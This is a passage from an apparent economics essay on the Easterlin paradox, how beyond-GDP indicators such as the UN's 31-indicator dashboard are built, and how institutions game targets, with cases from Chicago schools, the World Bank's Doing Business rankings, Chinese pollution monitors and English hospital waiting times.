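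If recessions lower satisfaction more than growth raises it, satisfaction could end a business cycle unchanged even though output has risen. Suppose that each 1% of growth adds 0.02 points to satisfaction and each 1% fall in output removes 0.06 points. If output starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year for six years, it reaches 112.6 and satisfaction rises by 0.24 points. If output then shrinks by 2% a year for two years, it falls to 108.2 and satisfaction falls by the same 0.24 points. After ten such cycles, output has more than doubled and satisfaction is unchanged.

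The example includes a lot of recession. Between 1959 and 2008, American output per person grew by about 2.2% a year, a net total of 108 percentage points. If a fall hurts three times as much as an equal rise helps, the falls would have had to add up to about 54 points to cancel the gains, far more than American recessions took away. If the falls added up to 12 points, a fall would have to hurt ten times as much as an equal rise helps. Loss aversion may therefore have reduced the long-run gains from growth, but it is unlikely to explain the flat trend in American life satisfaction by itself.

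Loss aversion cannot explain the decline in China's life satisfaction through falling output, because output kept rising. But it may also apply to security. Someone who gained a higher wage but lost a guaranteed job could well have felt the loss more.

### Growth that feeds on its own damage

In all these cases, growth and social losses happen together. The theory of defensive growth adds that the losses can cause growth. Suppose 1,000 families swim for free in a lake until a new factory pollutes it. Each family then spends $300 a year to use a private pool, and works longer hours to pay for it. GDP includes the factory's output and the $300,000 spent on the pool. The families swim as much as before but have less free time. If the extra production pollutes another lake, the process starts again.

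The same could happen with social capital. People who no longer trust their neighbours to watch the house may buy an alarm, and people with fewer friends nearby may spend more on entertainment at home. Poorer households would probably lose the most, since they can afford fewer substitutes.

The full cycle operates only if growth damages what people share, the damage leads them to buy more, and those purchases increase output. O'Connor cites studies on parts of this cycle. One from 2025 found that growth reduced trust in countries with high income inequality, so the damage may depend on how a country grows. Others from 2026 found that people consume more where inequality, distrust and pollution are worse. This fits the theory, but higher consumption can also cause pollution.

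*The costs of social and environmental degradation in affluent economies* (Slater and Sarracino, 2025) estimates that the equivalent of nearly half of growth is defensive. If this is correct, it would explain a great deal of the paradox, because much of the extra output would only make up for losses.

The estimate depends on a method called compensating differentials, which calculates how much extra income would offset a given problem. Suppose distrust lowers satisfaction by 0.1 points and one log unit of income raises it by 0.3 points. People's income would then have to rise by about 40% to offset the distrust, because e^(0.1/0.3) is about 1.4. If a log unit of income raised satisfaction by 0.6 points instead, the required rise would be about 18%.

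Such a calculation puts a value on the harm but does not show that people spent that amount on pools or alarms. It is also very sensitive to the estimated effect of income, which researchers on the Easterlin paradox dispute. If income has little effect on satisfaction, the compensation for almost any problem becomes enormous. The "nearly half" figure is therefore better evidence that social and environmental losses matter than that they drive growth.

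The shift of resources to more productive enterprises accounts for much of China's boom, so defensive growth is not needed to explain it.

### Full employment and safety nets

Easterlin credited full employment and safety nets with raising happiness, and the evidence is stronger for full employment. Besides the panel studies of people who lost their jobs, national data suggest that unemployment also affects the happiness of people who keep theirs. According to Easterlin and colleagues, the 2016 World Happiness Report found that in four eurozone countries hit hard by the financial crisis, unemployment had as large an effect on the fall in life ratings as the report's six usual predictors combined, including income and health.

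Researchers studying safety nets have mostly had to compare countries or look at changes over time. Easterlin and O'Connor's study of ten European countries found evidence of a benefit, while Founders Pledge's rougher test using welfare spending did not find one. forum.lu's *Richer and happier?* shows that changes in unemployment, inequality, trust and social spending together closely predict changes in life satisfaction in Luxembourg. But four predictors can easily fit a short series from one country, and a good fit does not show how much social spending contributed.

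In China, life satisfaction fell when the government weakened job security and welfare provision, and rose when it partly restored them. Because job security and welfare changed together, the case is better evidence for their combined effect than for the effect of either alone. Growth may also have helped pay for the restoration.

Easterlin and his co-authors considered central planning grossly inefficient and did not recommend returning to it. China could have restructured its unprofitable enterprises while giving laid-off workers better unemployment insurance and health coverage that did not depend on their employer. These protections would have addressed the losses that best match the fall in life satisfaction, though the evidence cannot show how much satisfaction they would have preserved.

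## How indicators beyond GDP are built and used

In the 1990s, China's GDP kept rising while tens of millions of workers lost secure jobs. A broader measure of progress would have shown this loss only if its designers had included job security. Designers have to decide which parts of life to cover, how to measure each one, how much weight to give it, and whether to combine the results into a single number. The best-known frameworks make these choices differently.

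| Framework | What it covers | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index | Health, schooling and income | Equal | One number per country |
| Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index | 33 indicators in nine domains | Equal across domains | One number, built up from individuals |
| Dashboard advised by Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi | Eight dimensions of well-being, plus sustainability | None | Separate indicators |
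| Life satisfaction | Whatever people consider when they answer | Each person's own | One average |

Bhutan's index starts from individuals instead of national averages. Interviewers check whether each person has enough in 33 respects, including sleep, housing, literacy and safety. Karma Ura, Sabina Alkire and Tshoki Zangmo explain in a 2012 guide that a person counts as happy if they have enough in at least 66% of these, by weight. The index is then:

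1 − (share of people not yet happy × average share of things they lack)

In 2010, Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index classed 59.1% of Bhutanese as not yet happy. On average, they lacked 43.4% of the things the index counts, which gives a score of about 0.74. Extra income for someone who already has enough does not raise the score. Life satisfaction carries only about 4% of the weight, so people classed as happy have not necessarily said that they are.

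In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring progress. Their 2009 report recommended a dashboard, a set of separate indicators shown side by side. They compared it to the dials in a car, arguing that one number combining speed and remaining fuel would be useless to the driver.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

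Two imaginary countries show how much the weights matter. Each country is scored from 0 to 1 on each of health, schooling and income, and the last two columns give weighted averages of those scores.

| | Health | Schooling | Income | Equal weights | Health counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.733 | 0.775 |
| Country B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

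Country B is ahead with equal weights, but Country A is ahead if health counts double, though nothing has changed in either country. The ranking switches once the weight on health is more than a third larger than the weight on income. The geometric mean used in the HDI produces the same reversal in this example.

Equal weights on the scores can also hide unequal trade-offs between the things they measure. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $50,000 per person, one more year of life expectancy offsets a fall in income of nearly $5,000 in the HDI. In a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,500, it offsets a fall of only about $100. This roughly 50-fold difference follows from the formula, and nobody at the UNDP chose it. The economist Martin Ravallion criticised the index for such trade-offs in 2012.

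*Counting What Counts* (2026), a report by the UN-appointed High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, reviews ways to weight indicators and calls equal weights transparent but "essentially arbitrary". Statisticians can instead derive weights from patterns in the data, but two indicators that rise and fall together are not necessarily important to anyone. Experts or public consultations can also set the weights, but the result then depends on who takes part.

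Designers can also base the weights on the trade-offs people say they would make. The IMF's *The search continues for a better gauge of prosperity than GDP alone* (2021) describes a 2014 survey covering 136 aspects of well-being, in which researchers estimated weights from people's choices between policies. Such weights are easier to defend against the charge of being arbitrary than equal weights are. But people disagree about what matters, so any single set of weights will still conflict with some people's priorities. A statistical office can at least publish the point at which a ranking switches, as in the example, so readers can see how much the ranking depends on the weights.

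### The case for life satisfaction as the headline

A dashboard doesn't need weights, but its users still have to decide what matters most. For the two imaginary countries, it would show that one is healthier and the other richer. A minister in either country could cite the indicator on which their country did better.

Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026), in *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, consider this a major reason dashboards have had little political influence, even though more than 70% of OECD members have developed frameworks built around them. They propose keeping the dashboard but making life satisfaction its headline indicator. The other indicators would describe conditions such as income, health and trust, and researchers would estimate how much each contributes to satisfaction. O'Connor and Veenhoven, who took opposite sides on the Easterlin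 paradox, are both co-authors, so the proposal does not depend on how that dispute ends.

Their main argument is that people weigh up their own lives when they answer, so experts do not have to do it for them. Experts can miss something important. For example, American women have reported declining happiness since the 1970s, although the pay gap has narrowed and many other conditions have improved. An index of those conditions would have shown progress and missed the decline. Burger and colleagues also cite a 2019 comparison of six frameworks, which found that frameworks started by governments and other powerful institutions tended to rank countries much as GDP does.

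Yin and colleagues reported in 2023 that the HDI, too, had risen without life satisfaction rising. Adding health and schooling to income is therefore not enough to make an index follow satisfaction over time. The extra progress may still have been worthwhile. The HDI counts longer lives, which average satisfaction misses because it covers only the people alive to answer. If life expectancy rises from 70 to 78 and people rate every year at 6.5, the average stays at 6.5, even though each person gets eight more years at that level.

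Burger and colleagues discuss several weaknesses of their own proposal, including Sen's 1985 objection that very poor people may report being satisfied because they have adjusted to their circumstances. They reply that homeless people typically report lower satisfaction and that adaptation is incomplete. Both replies are reasonable, but neither addresses rescaling, which could keep a large change from showing up in the headline figure, as may have happened in wartime Ukraine.

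Life satisfaction also doesn't account for the future. A country could raise it for a decade by using up its forests and fisheries. Burger and colleagues accept this and recommend further indicators for sustainability and inequality. If satisfaction then rises while the environment deteriorates, a government again has to decide how much weight to give each, which is the problem the headline indicator was supposed to solve.

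### The UN's 31 indicators

In 2024, UN member states asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. The Secretary-General appointed 14 experts in May 2025, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as co-chairs. The group published *Counting What Counts* in May 2026. Close to half of its 31 indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which countries already report on.

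| Component | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, human rights and respect for the planet | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, homicides, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Gini coefficient, women's pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, environmental assets |

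The life satisfaction figure is the average Cantril ladder score. The loneliness figure is the share of people who say they felt lonely for a lot of the previous day. Both come from Gallup, and the group wants governments to run their own surveys to reduce reliance on a private company.

The group restricted the dashboard to outcomes and left out what it calls enablers, such as research and technological capacity, to keep the results easy to interpret. A government can double its spending on schools without teaching more children to read, so the dashboard records the share of children who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics. The group did not apply this rule strictly. One indicator is the share of rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road, and a road is useful mainly for the places it lets people reach. Burger and colleagues count even income and education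 as conditions for a good life rather than outcomes.

Much of the data is old. Statistical offices publish GDP every quarter, whereas several of the 31 indicators appear two to four years late on average. In early 2026, the latest figures for air pollution in cities were from 2019, and the biodiversity series ended in 2014. Only 18% of countries had data on satisfaction with people's last experience of public services. The group wants every indicator at least once a year, which will require a lot of money for statistical offices in poor countries. Life satisfaction is among the quicker measures, since Gallup asks about it every year in more than 140 countries. Burger and colleagues suggest short, frequent surveys to speed it up. But because life satisfaction may respond slowly to policy, they would judge a new labour law first by its effect on unemployment.

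### Two headline designs and no agreement

The experts agreed that a headline indicator would be useful but could not agree on one, so they described two options. The first takes household disposable income per person and adjusts it for inequality. The adjustment raises the score of countries more equal than a fixed reference level and lowers the score of less equal ones. The group left the formula open, but a simple version would multiply average income by (100 − Gini coefficient) / (100 − reference level). With an average income of $30,000, a Gini coefficient of 40 and a reference level of 35, the result is $30,000 × (100 − 40) / (100 − 35), or about $27,700.

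The second option reduces this figure further if a country falls short of a benchmark, such as the world median, in health, environmental quality or other areas. A 5% penalty for poor health would bring the $27,700 down to about $26,300. As described, this option gives no credit for improvement above the benchmark. The group considers setting the size of the penalties one of the hardest problems, because they should reflect people's preferences and researchers have good estimates for only a few areas, such as life expectancy.

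Both designs start from income, and the group did not name life satisfaction as a component of either. A country whose income grew while satisfaction stagnated could therefore still record steady progress. Two months earlier, *Progressing Beyond GDP* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026) had proposed another headline indicator, Gross National Sustainable Development, through a network of UN economists.

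### What the UN group says about AI

The group discusses AI mainly as a change whose effects GDP would measure poorly. It thinks AI could speed up productivity growth but also bring mass unemployment and new weapons, and it calls judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "myopic". It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which eventually raised average incomes but left many people's living standards stagnant for decades. It adds that GDP misses much of the value of free digital services.

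None of the 31 indicators measures AI directly. The closest is the share of young people and adults with computer skills, which the group acknowledges does not fully capture who benefits from digital technology and who is put at risk. The group expects AI to affect every part of the framework and wants statisticians to keep revising the indicators as it does. It also suggests using AI to process data and fill gaps in official statistics, but does not discuss AI systems that would use the indicators to make decisions.

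### The intergovernmental talks

Governments began discussing the report on the day of its release, in talks led by Spain and Guyana. According to the United Nations (2026), member states broadly welcomed it but worried about missing data and the cost of collecting more. More than 160 governments, organisations and other contributors sent comments over the summer. According to the resulting paper, finished on 4 September, contributors remained divided on a headline number. Some wanted none, some a few, and others a single composite index.

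The talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia and are meant to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Some countries have already begun work on indicators. The research institute IISD reported that at a UN event in July, a Mexican official said the country had matched existing data to 21 of the 31 indicators, and a British official said the United Kingdom already reported on 59 indicators of its own. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed reactions to the report and found that the most common recommendation was to develop one or more headline indicators. They also expect many low-income countries to struggle to track all 31 indicators without outside money and training.

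### New Zealand's wellbeing budgets

Governments may collect better indicators without using them. New Zealand made the best-known attempt to use them. For its first "wellbeing budget", in 2019, the Treasury used a dashboard to draw up 12 possible priorities, which were cut to five after consultation, according to the OECD's *New Zealand's Living Standards Framework and He Ara Waiora framework*. The dashboard influenced the agenda, but people still had to choose among the priorities.

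New Zealand's Parliament wrote the approach into law in 2020. The law required the finance minister to state the wellbeing objectives that would guide each budget, and the Treasury to report on the country's wellbeing every four years. A different government repealed both requirements through the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* (2026), which took effect on 1 July 2026. The finance minister, Nicola Willis, argued that a strong economy and better public services already advance wellbeing, according to the New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026).

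The repeal does not show that wellbeing budgets failed. The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) found that the extra objectives complicated the budget process and were hard to tell apart from the government's other priorities, but said it was unclear whether the requirements had achieved their purpose. The Treasury's own reviewers criticised it for not consulting the public, and the New Zealand Government stated that no published review or evaluation had informed the bill. Supporters have no better evidence. Gail Duncan's opinion piece for Waatea News, *Beyond the Bottom Line* (2026), links record homelessness to the loss of the wellbeing approach but does not show that one caused the other.

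Future governments can still set wellbeing objectives, but the repeal shows how easily a new majority can remove such a law. In May 2026, five weeks after the repeal passed, the UN experts listed New Zealand's wellbeing budgets among their examples of how such measures gain "durable traction".

### Wales and the United Kingdom

Wales went further than New Zealand with its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which sets seven national goals, requires public bodies to work towards them and created an independent commissioner to speak for future generations. In 2019 the commissioner opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the First Minister cancelled it. It is unclear whether the Act changed the decision, because the First Minister gave the cost and the environmental damage as his reasons, and a planning inspector had recommended building the road while the Act was in force.

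The Act is also hard to enforce. When campaigners tried to use it to stop a school closure, a High Court judge refused to hear the case and described the duty as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". Wales's Auditor General concluded in 2025 that the Act had influenced how public bodies work but had not produced the system-wide change it was meant to bring.

In 2021, the UK Treasury published guidance for civil servants on how to include life satisfaction when they compare a policy's costs and benefits. The unit is the WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. The Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from the value the Treasury places on a year of good health, and the higher one from research on how much income raises life satisfaction. If income had half the effect that this research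 found, the higher figure would roughly double.

If a scheme against loneliness cost £500,000 and raised the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.1 points for a year, it would produce 100 WELLBYs, worth £1.3 million, and so seem well worth its cost. But an effect of 0.1 points is hard to measure. In a trial with 1,000 participants and 1,000 people in a control group, chance alone would leave a 95% range from about −0.08 to 0.28 points, or from a loss of £1 million to a gain of £3.6 million. Surveying everyone both before and after the scheme would narrow the range.

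Burger and colleagues say the United Kingdom uses life satisfaction in decision-making more extensively than any other country. They cite the guidance itself as evidence, but do not identify any spending decision that would have gone differently without it.

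## How institutions game their targets

The designers of dashboards and headline indicators want governments to act on them. But once an indicator becomes a target, the people judged by it have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest. Gaming an indicator means raising it without improving what it stands for, or even while making that worse.

### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to target the growth of the money supply because it had moved closely with total spending, and so with inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money with the most stable record. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Goodhart noticed the breakdown was worst for the measures chosen as targets. He concluded that a statistical pattern "will tend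 to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation.

Institutions can game a target without cheating. From late 1973, the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. In response, banks helped companies borrow through bills of exchange, which the money figures did not include. Measured money grew more slowly, but much of the borrowing had moved outside the figures.

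The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart described a relationship between two statistics and said only that it tends to collapse. Strathern's version applies to every measure without exception, so it rules out useful targets.

In the same decade, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made a claim that went beyond Goodhart's law. He argued in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979) that the more a society bases decisions on an indicator, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will also distort the activity it was meant to monitor. This second effect is the one Goodhart's law leaves out. Campbell's examples include American police forces judged by the share of crimes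 they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed. This made the police look more effective, but it also meant that the courts were more lenient with people who had confessed to more crimes. Campbell acknowledged that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

### Why rewards draw effort from unmeasured work

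Targets can do harm even when everyone reports honestly. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows why with a mathematical model of a worker with several tasks. In one example, a teacher can spend time on basic skills, which a test measures, or on curiosity and clear writing, which it does not. She likes her work up to a point, so on a fixed salary she does some of both. A bonus for test scores makes an hour spent on tested skills worth more to her, so she spends less time on curiosity and writing.

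In a simple case, the model shows how large the bonus should be. Suppose an extra hour on tested skills is worth B₁ to the pupils and an hour on untested skills is worth B₂. Each hour that the bonus adds to tested teaching takes d hours from untested teaching. If test scores reflected her effort perfectly, the best bonus per hour would be:

best bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

With B₁ = $10, B₂ = $8 and d = 0.5, the best bonus is $6, less than the $10 that an hour of tested teaching is worth. If an hour of untested teaching is worth $20 instead, the best bonus is zero. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, d is negative and the best bonus is more than $10. When scores depend partly on luck, the best bonus moves closer to zero, because teachers dislike having their pay depend on chance.

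In a more extreme case, the two tasks are equally tiring per hour and the unmeasured one is essential. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all effort away from the unmeasured one, so a fixed salary is best. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, because otherwise a fixed salary would produce no work.

An employer can also split the work, putting easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and the rest in another with weak rewards. Some evidence on how firms pay people fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees, who also own the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90% of extra sales revenue. Managers of company-owned restaurants usually get no bonus, perhaps because a bonus for this month's sales would lead them to neglect the restaurant's future. This evidence doesn't show how much harm a badly chosen bonus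 would do.

The model mainly describes how institutions shift their effort. Institutions also game targets by reporting false figures or choosing which people and events to count, and each kind of gaming needs a different check.

### False reporting

Most governments would like to report strong growth, but autocrats have fewer journalists and opposition politicians checking their figures. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP growth with satellite images of lights at night in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. These lights tend to get brighter as an economy grows and are hard to fake. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and he estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

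The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* gives the example of a true growth rate of 2% reported as 2.7%. Over 21 years, this would make total growth of 52% look like 75%. Five of the 20 fastest-growing countries were democracies in the official figures, compared with ten after Martinez's correction.

The gap remains when Martinez allows for differences in economic structure and level of development, and it is larger where governments have more reason to exaggerate. This is evidence against the possibility that autocracies simply produce less light for each dollar of output. He also told the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022) that autocracies inflate government spending and public investment but not trade figures, which their trading partners also record. Differences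 in street lighting would not easily explain that pattern. The 35% figure is an average, so it cannot show that any particular government lied.

A country that exaggerates its growth will seem to have gained less satisfaction from it, but this effect is probably too small to explain the Easterlin paradox. If every country in Easterlin and O'Connor's Gallup data had overstated its growth by 35%, correcting this would raise the slope of satisfaction against growth from 0.002 to 0.0027, still far below the 0.007 that would match the satisfaction gap between rich and poor countries. The slope could change by more or less than this if some countries exaggerated more than others.

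Teachers have falsified scores too. In 1996, Chicago began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and holding back pupils who failed a test. In a 2003 study, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classrooms where teachers or administrators had altered answer sheets. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for unusual blocks of identical answers. For example, it is suspicious if half a class gives the same correct answers to several hard questions after getting easier ones wrong.

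Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago elementary classrooms each year, and more often when the incentives to cheat grew. To help them check their detection method, the school district retested about 120 classrooms in 2002, with outsiders handling the answer sheets. Scores in the suspected classrooms fell by an average of more than one school year's progress, while classes with large but apparently honest gains kept almost all of them.

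If cheating raised scores by a year's worth of progress in 5% of classes, a district's average would rise by only a twentieth of a year. The district could therefore still use the average to track its overall progress. Using the scores to identify its best teachers would be much riskier, because teachers who cheated would be heavily overrepresented at the top.

### Choosing whom or what to count

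From 2003, the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports assessed how easy each country's rules made it to run a company, and soon began to rank countries. According to Verdict, leaders including David Cameron, Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin set national targets based on the ranking, and the Bank made some of its loans conditional on a country improving its rank. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report* reports that the project covered 190 countries and 41 indicators, with about 490,000 data points a year, or roughly 2,600 per country.

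In October 2017, the World Bank's finished Doing Business ranking put China 85th, down from 78th, while the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a law firm's report, found that aides to the Bank's president and its chief executive first explored changing the method. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China to 70th. Using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results would also have helped China, but it would have raised similar countries too.

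Staff instead looked for data points that were open to reasonable dispute, and changed three. One change gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. The changes raised China's score by nearly one point and put it back in 78th place. In the 2020 report, staff altered data so that Saudi Arabia overtook Jordan as the most improved country, while changes to Azerbaijan's data removed it from the list of top improvers.

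Employees reported these changes only after a manager they feared had left. No statistical test had detected the changes. The World Bank (2020) then reviewed five years of reports and corrected the data for four countries. It ended the series in 2021. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, rejected the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The investigators found no proof that the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had ordered the changes.

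In this case the Bank, not the countries it ranked, gamed the ranking. Besides ranking countries, the Bank sold governments advice on improving their business rules, so a country's rise made the advice look effective. Goodhart noted more generally that authorities that set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may ignore signs of manipulation.

In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but each service decided which calls were life-threatening. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that the share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% in some services to over 50% in others. Differences in how ill people were could hardly explain such a range. Some services also falsified their response times. When analysts plotted all the times, many fell just under eight minutes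 and very few just over. About a third of services turned out to have "corrected" their times.

Hospitals had a different target, which was to treat and discharge or admit emergency patients within four hours. Bevan and Hood describe patients waiting in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of meeting the target, because the four hours began only when they came in. Part of their wait therefore went uncounted, though it was no shorter, and the ambulances could not answer other calls.

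### Moving effort to the target

In a case that Bevan and Hood cite, the Bristol Eye Hospital met its waiting-time targets for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Patients with conditions such as glaucoma need follow-up because they can lose their sight gradually. The hospital's incident reports showed that at least 25 patients had lost vision over two years because of delays. The waiting times recorded for new patients were accurate, so auditors checking them would have found nothing wrong.

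Researchers can detect shifts of effort in schools by comparing results on a test that counts with results on one that does not. Jacob (2005) did this for Chicago. After the city's 1996 reforms, maths and reading scores rose sharply on the test that had consequences for schools and pupils, but younger pupils did no better on a state test with little at stake. Much of the improvement came from skills specific to the first test and from pupils trying harder on it. Teachers also gave less attention to science and social studies and placed more pupils in special education, where their scores often did not count.

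A gap between results on two tests does not prove that all the extra effort was wasted. The tests may cover different topics, and pupils may not take a test seriously when nothing depends on it. The comparison does show how far the gains carried over to a different test.

### What automatic monitors revealed in China

Governments can make false reporting harder by not letting people measure their own performance. China judged city officials partly on air quality, but local governments ran the monitoring stations. One common target was the number of "blue-sky days", when a pollution index was 100 or lower. In 2014, Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang found that about half the cities they studied had suspiciously few days just above the limit compared with just below it.

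From 2012, China's central government introduced automatic monitors that sent their readings directly to Beijing. In a 2022 study, Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu used the change to measure how much pollution had been underreported before. Stations switched on different dates, and there was no reason to expect actual pollution to jump on the day a station switched. Any sudden rise in reported pollution on that day should therefore come from the change in measurement.

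Across 654 stations, reported levels of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. A city that had reported 100 units now reported 135, so the old figures had been about 26% too low. Satellite data showed no matching jump in pollution. The study could not observe officials altering numbers, and some of the difference may have come from better equipment. But underreporting was greater where the air was dirtier, which would be expected if officials had been hiding bad results.

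Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, which suggests that the false figures had led residents to take fewer precautions.

Automatic monitors did not end gaming. Environmental officials in the city of Xi'an could no longer change the readings on paper, so in 2016 they stuffed cotton yarn into the monitors to filter the air. A court jailed several of them the following year. But satellite-based estimates show that fine-particle pollution in China did fall, by about 40% between 2013 and 2021. China also closed coal boilers and restricted heavy industry as part of the same national campaign, so the decline cannot be attributed to the monitors alone.

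### Targets that worked

Waiting times in English hospitals are some of the best evidence that targets can work. In 2001, some patients waited up to 18 months for a planned operation. The government lowered the maximum wait in stages, to six months by the end of 2005. Under a policy that critics called "targets and terror", it published each hospital's results, and managers who missed their targets could lose their jobs.

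Waits might have fallen anyway, because the government was also spending much more on health care. Carol Propper, Matt Sutton, Carolyn Whitnall and Frank Windmeijer therefore compared England with Scotland, which had a similar free health service and rising budgets but did not adopt the same policy. If, for example, the share of patients waiting over six months fell from 25% to 10% in England and from 25% to 22% in Scotland, the estimated effect of the targets would be the difference between the two falls, 12 percentage points.

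Their 2008 study found that long waits fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the effect differed between the two. In 2010 they looked for the damage that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, and found no sign that hospitals had cut back on less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health. The comparison still assumes that the two countries would otherwise have followed similar trends, and no study can check every kind of care that might have suffered.

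The four-hour target for emergency patients also seems to have done more good than harm, despite the queues of ambulances. The share of patients who waited longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in 2004. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye later found that many patients left emergency departments just before the four-hour mark, often because doctors admitted them to a ward. That looks like gaming, and some of the admissions were probably unnecessary. But Gruber, Hoe and Stoye also estimate that the target cut affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and their death rate by about 14%. The fall in deaths is less certain than the cluster of departures just before four hours, because estimating it requires a model of what would have happened without the target.

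Good average results can hide terrible care at individual hospitals. Patients at Stafford Hospital suffered appalling neglect between 2005 and 2009. A public inquiry led by the lawyer Robert Francis concluded that managers had put waiting-time targets, finances and the hospital's bid for greater independence ahead of acceptable care. Propper's results make it unlikely that hospitals generally did the same, but they would not have helped a regulator identify Stafford.

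### When targets hold up

Gaming depends on how much people gain from it and how likely they are to get away with it. Suppose a manager would gain $2,000 by faking a figure and lose $50,000 if caught. With a 2% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $1,000, so faking pays. If audits raise the chance to 10%, the expected loss becomes $5,000 and faking no longer pays. Cutting the reward to $500 would also remove the incentive, without any extra audits.

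Campbell observed that people in Chicago distrusted the vote count despite its elaborate safeguards but trusted the census, which had few. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while little had depended on the census until recently. Moderate rewards therefore make sense when figures are easy to fake. But English managers risked losing their jobs, and waiting times still improved, so targets can work even when the stakes are high. High stakes seem most dangerous when the people being judged also control the data, as they did in Chicago's classrooms and at China's old monitoring stations.

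Independent data helped in every case of false reporting. Satellite data revealed exaggerated growth, a supervised retest confirmed altered test answers, and automatic monitors exposed underreported pollution. For *Doing Business*, Machen and colleagues recommended regular outside audits and suggested letting other researchers examine the underlying data. Bevan and Hood also proposed making measurement less predictable. Some English hospitals knew which week inspectors would use to judge emergency waits and brought in extra staff for that week. Measuring random weeks would have made this much harder.

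Some outcomes are also harder to fake than others. A patient knows whether she has had her operation, and the hospital needs a surgeon and an operating theatre to provide it. But a government can earn an extra point by passing a rule about secured loans without making it easier for any company to borrow. Even a real outcome can be a poor target if it covers too little of what matters, as the patients in Bristol found.

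Adding measures can protect the neglected work, but only if the new ones cover it. A target for follow-up appointments might have prevented some of the harm in Bristol. *Doing Business* already had 41 indicators, and they gave little protection because the Bank combined them into one ranking, where changing three data points moved China seven places. Publishing the indicators separately, as a dashboard, would have made those changes less rewarding, since no single rank would have depended on them. But each extra target takes time to record and check, and some work, such as comforting a frightened patient, may remain unmeasured however many targets a hospital has. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that rewards for the measured work should then stay weak, unless different people can do the two kinds of work.

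## What happens when satisfaction scores become the target

Institutions can influence how people answer satisfaction surveys, even without handling the answers as Chicago's teachers handled their pupils' answer sheets. Some economists want governments to maximize reported satisfaction instead of GDP, and it looks like a safer target than most because governments do not fill in the surveys themselves.

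An institution can raise its average satisfaction score by improving people's lives, by changing who answers or how they answer, or by lowering what people expect. The published average doesn't show which of these happened. Suppose a town's average is 6.5, and a tenth of its residents average 4. If the survey moves online and those residents stop answering, the average rises to about 6.8, a larger increase than most policies could produce, although nobody's life has changed.

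### The case against a happiness target

In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, Frey and Stutzer (2008) object only to maximizing average satisfaction. They accept that surveys measure well-being reasonably well, and they consider the average better than GDP in one respect, because it gives everyone equal weight while GDP gives more weight to people who spend more.

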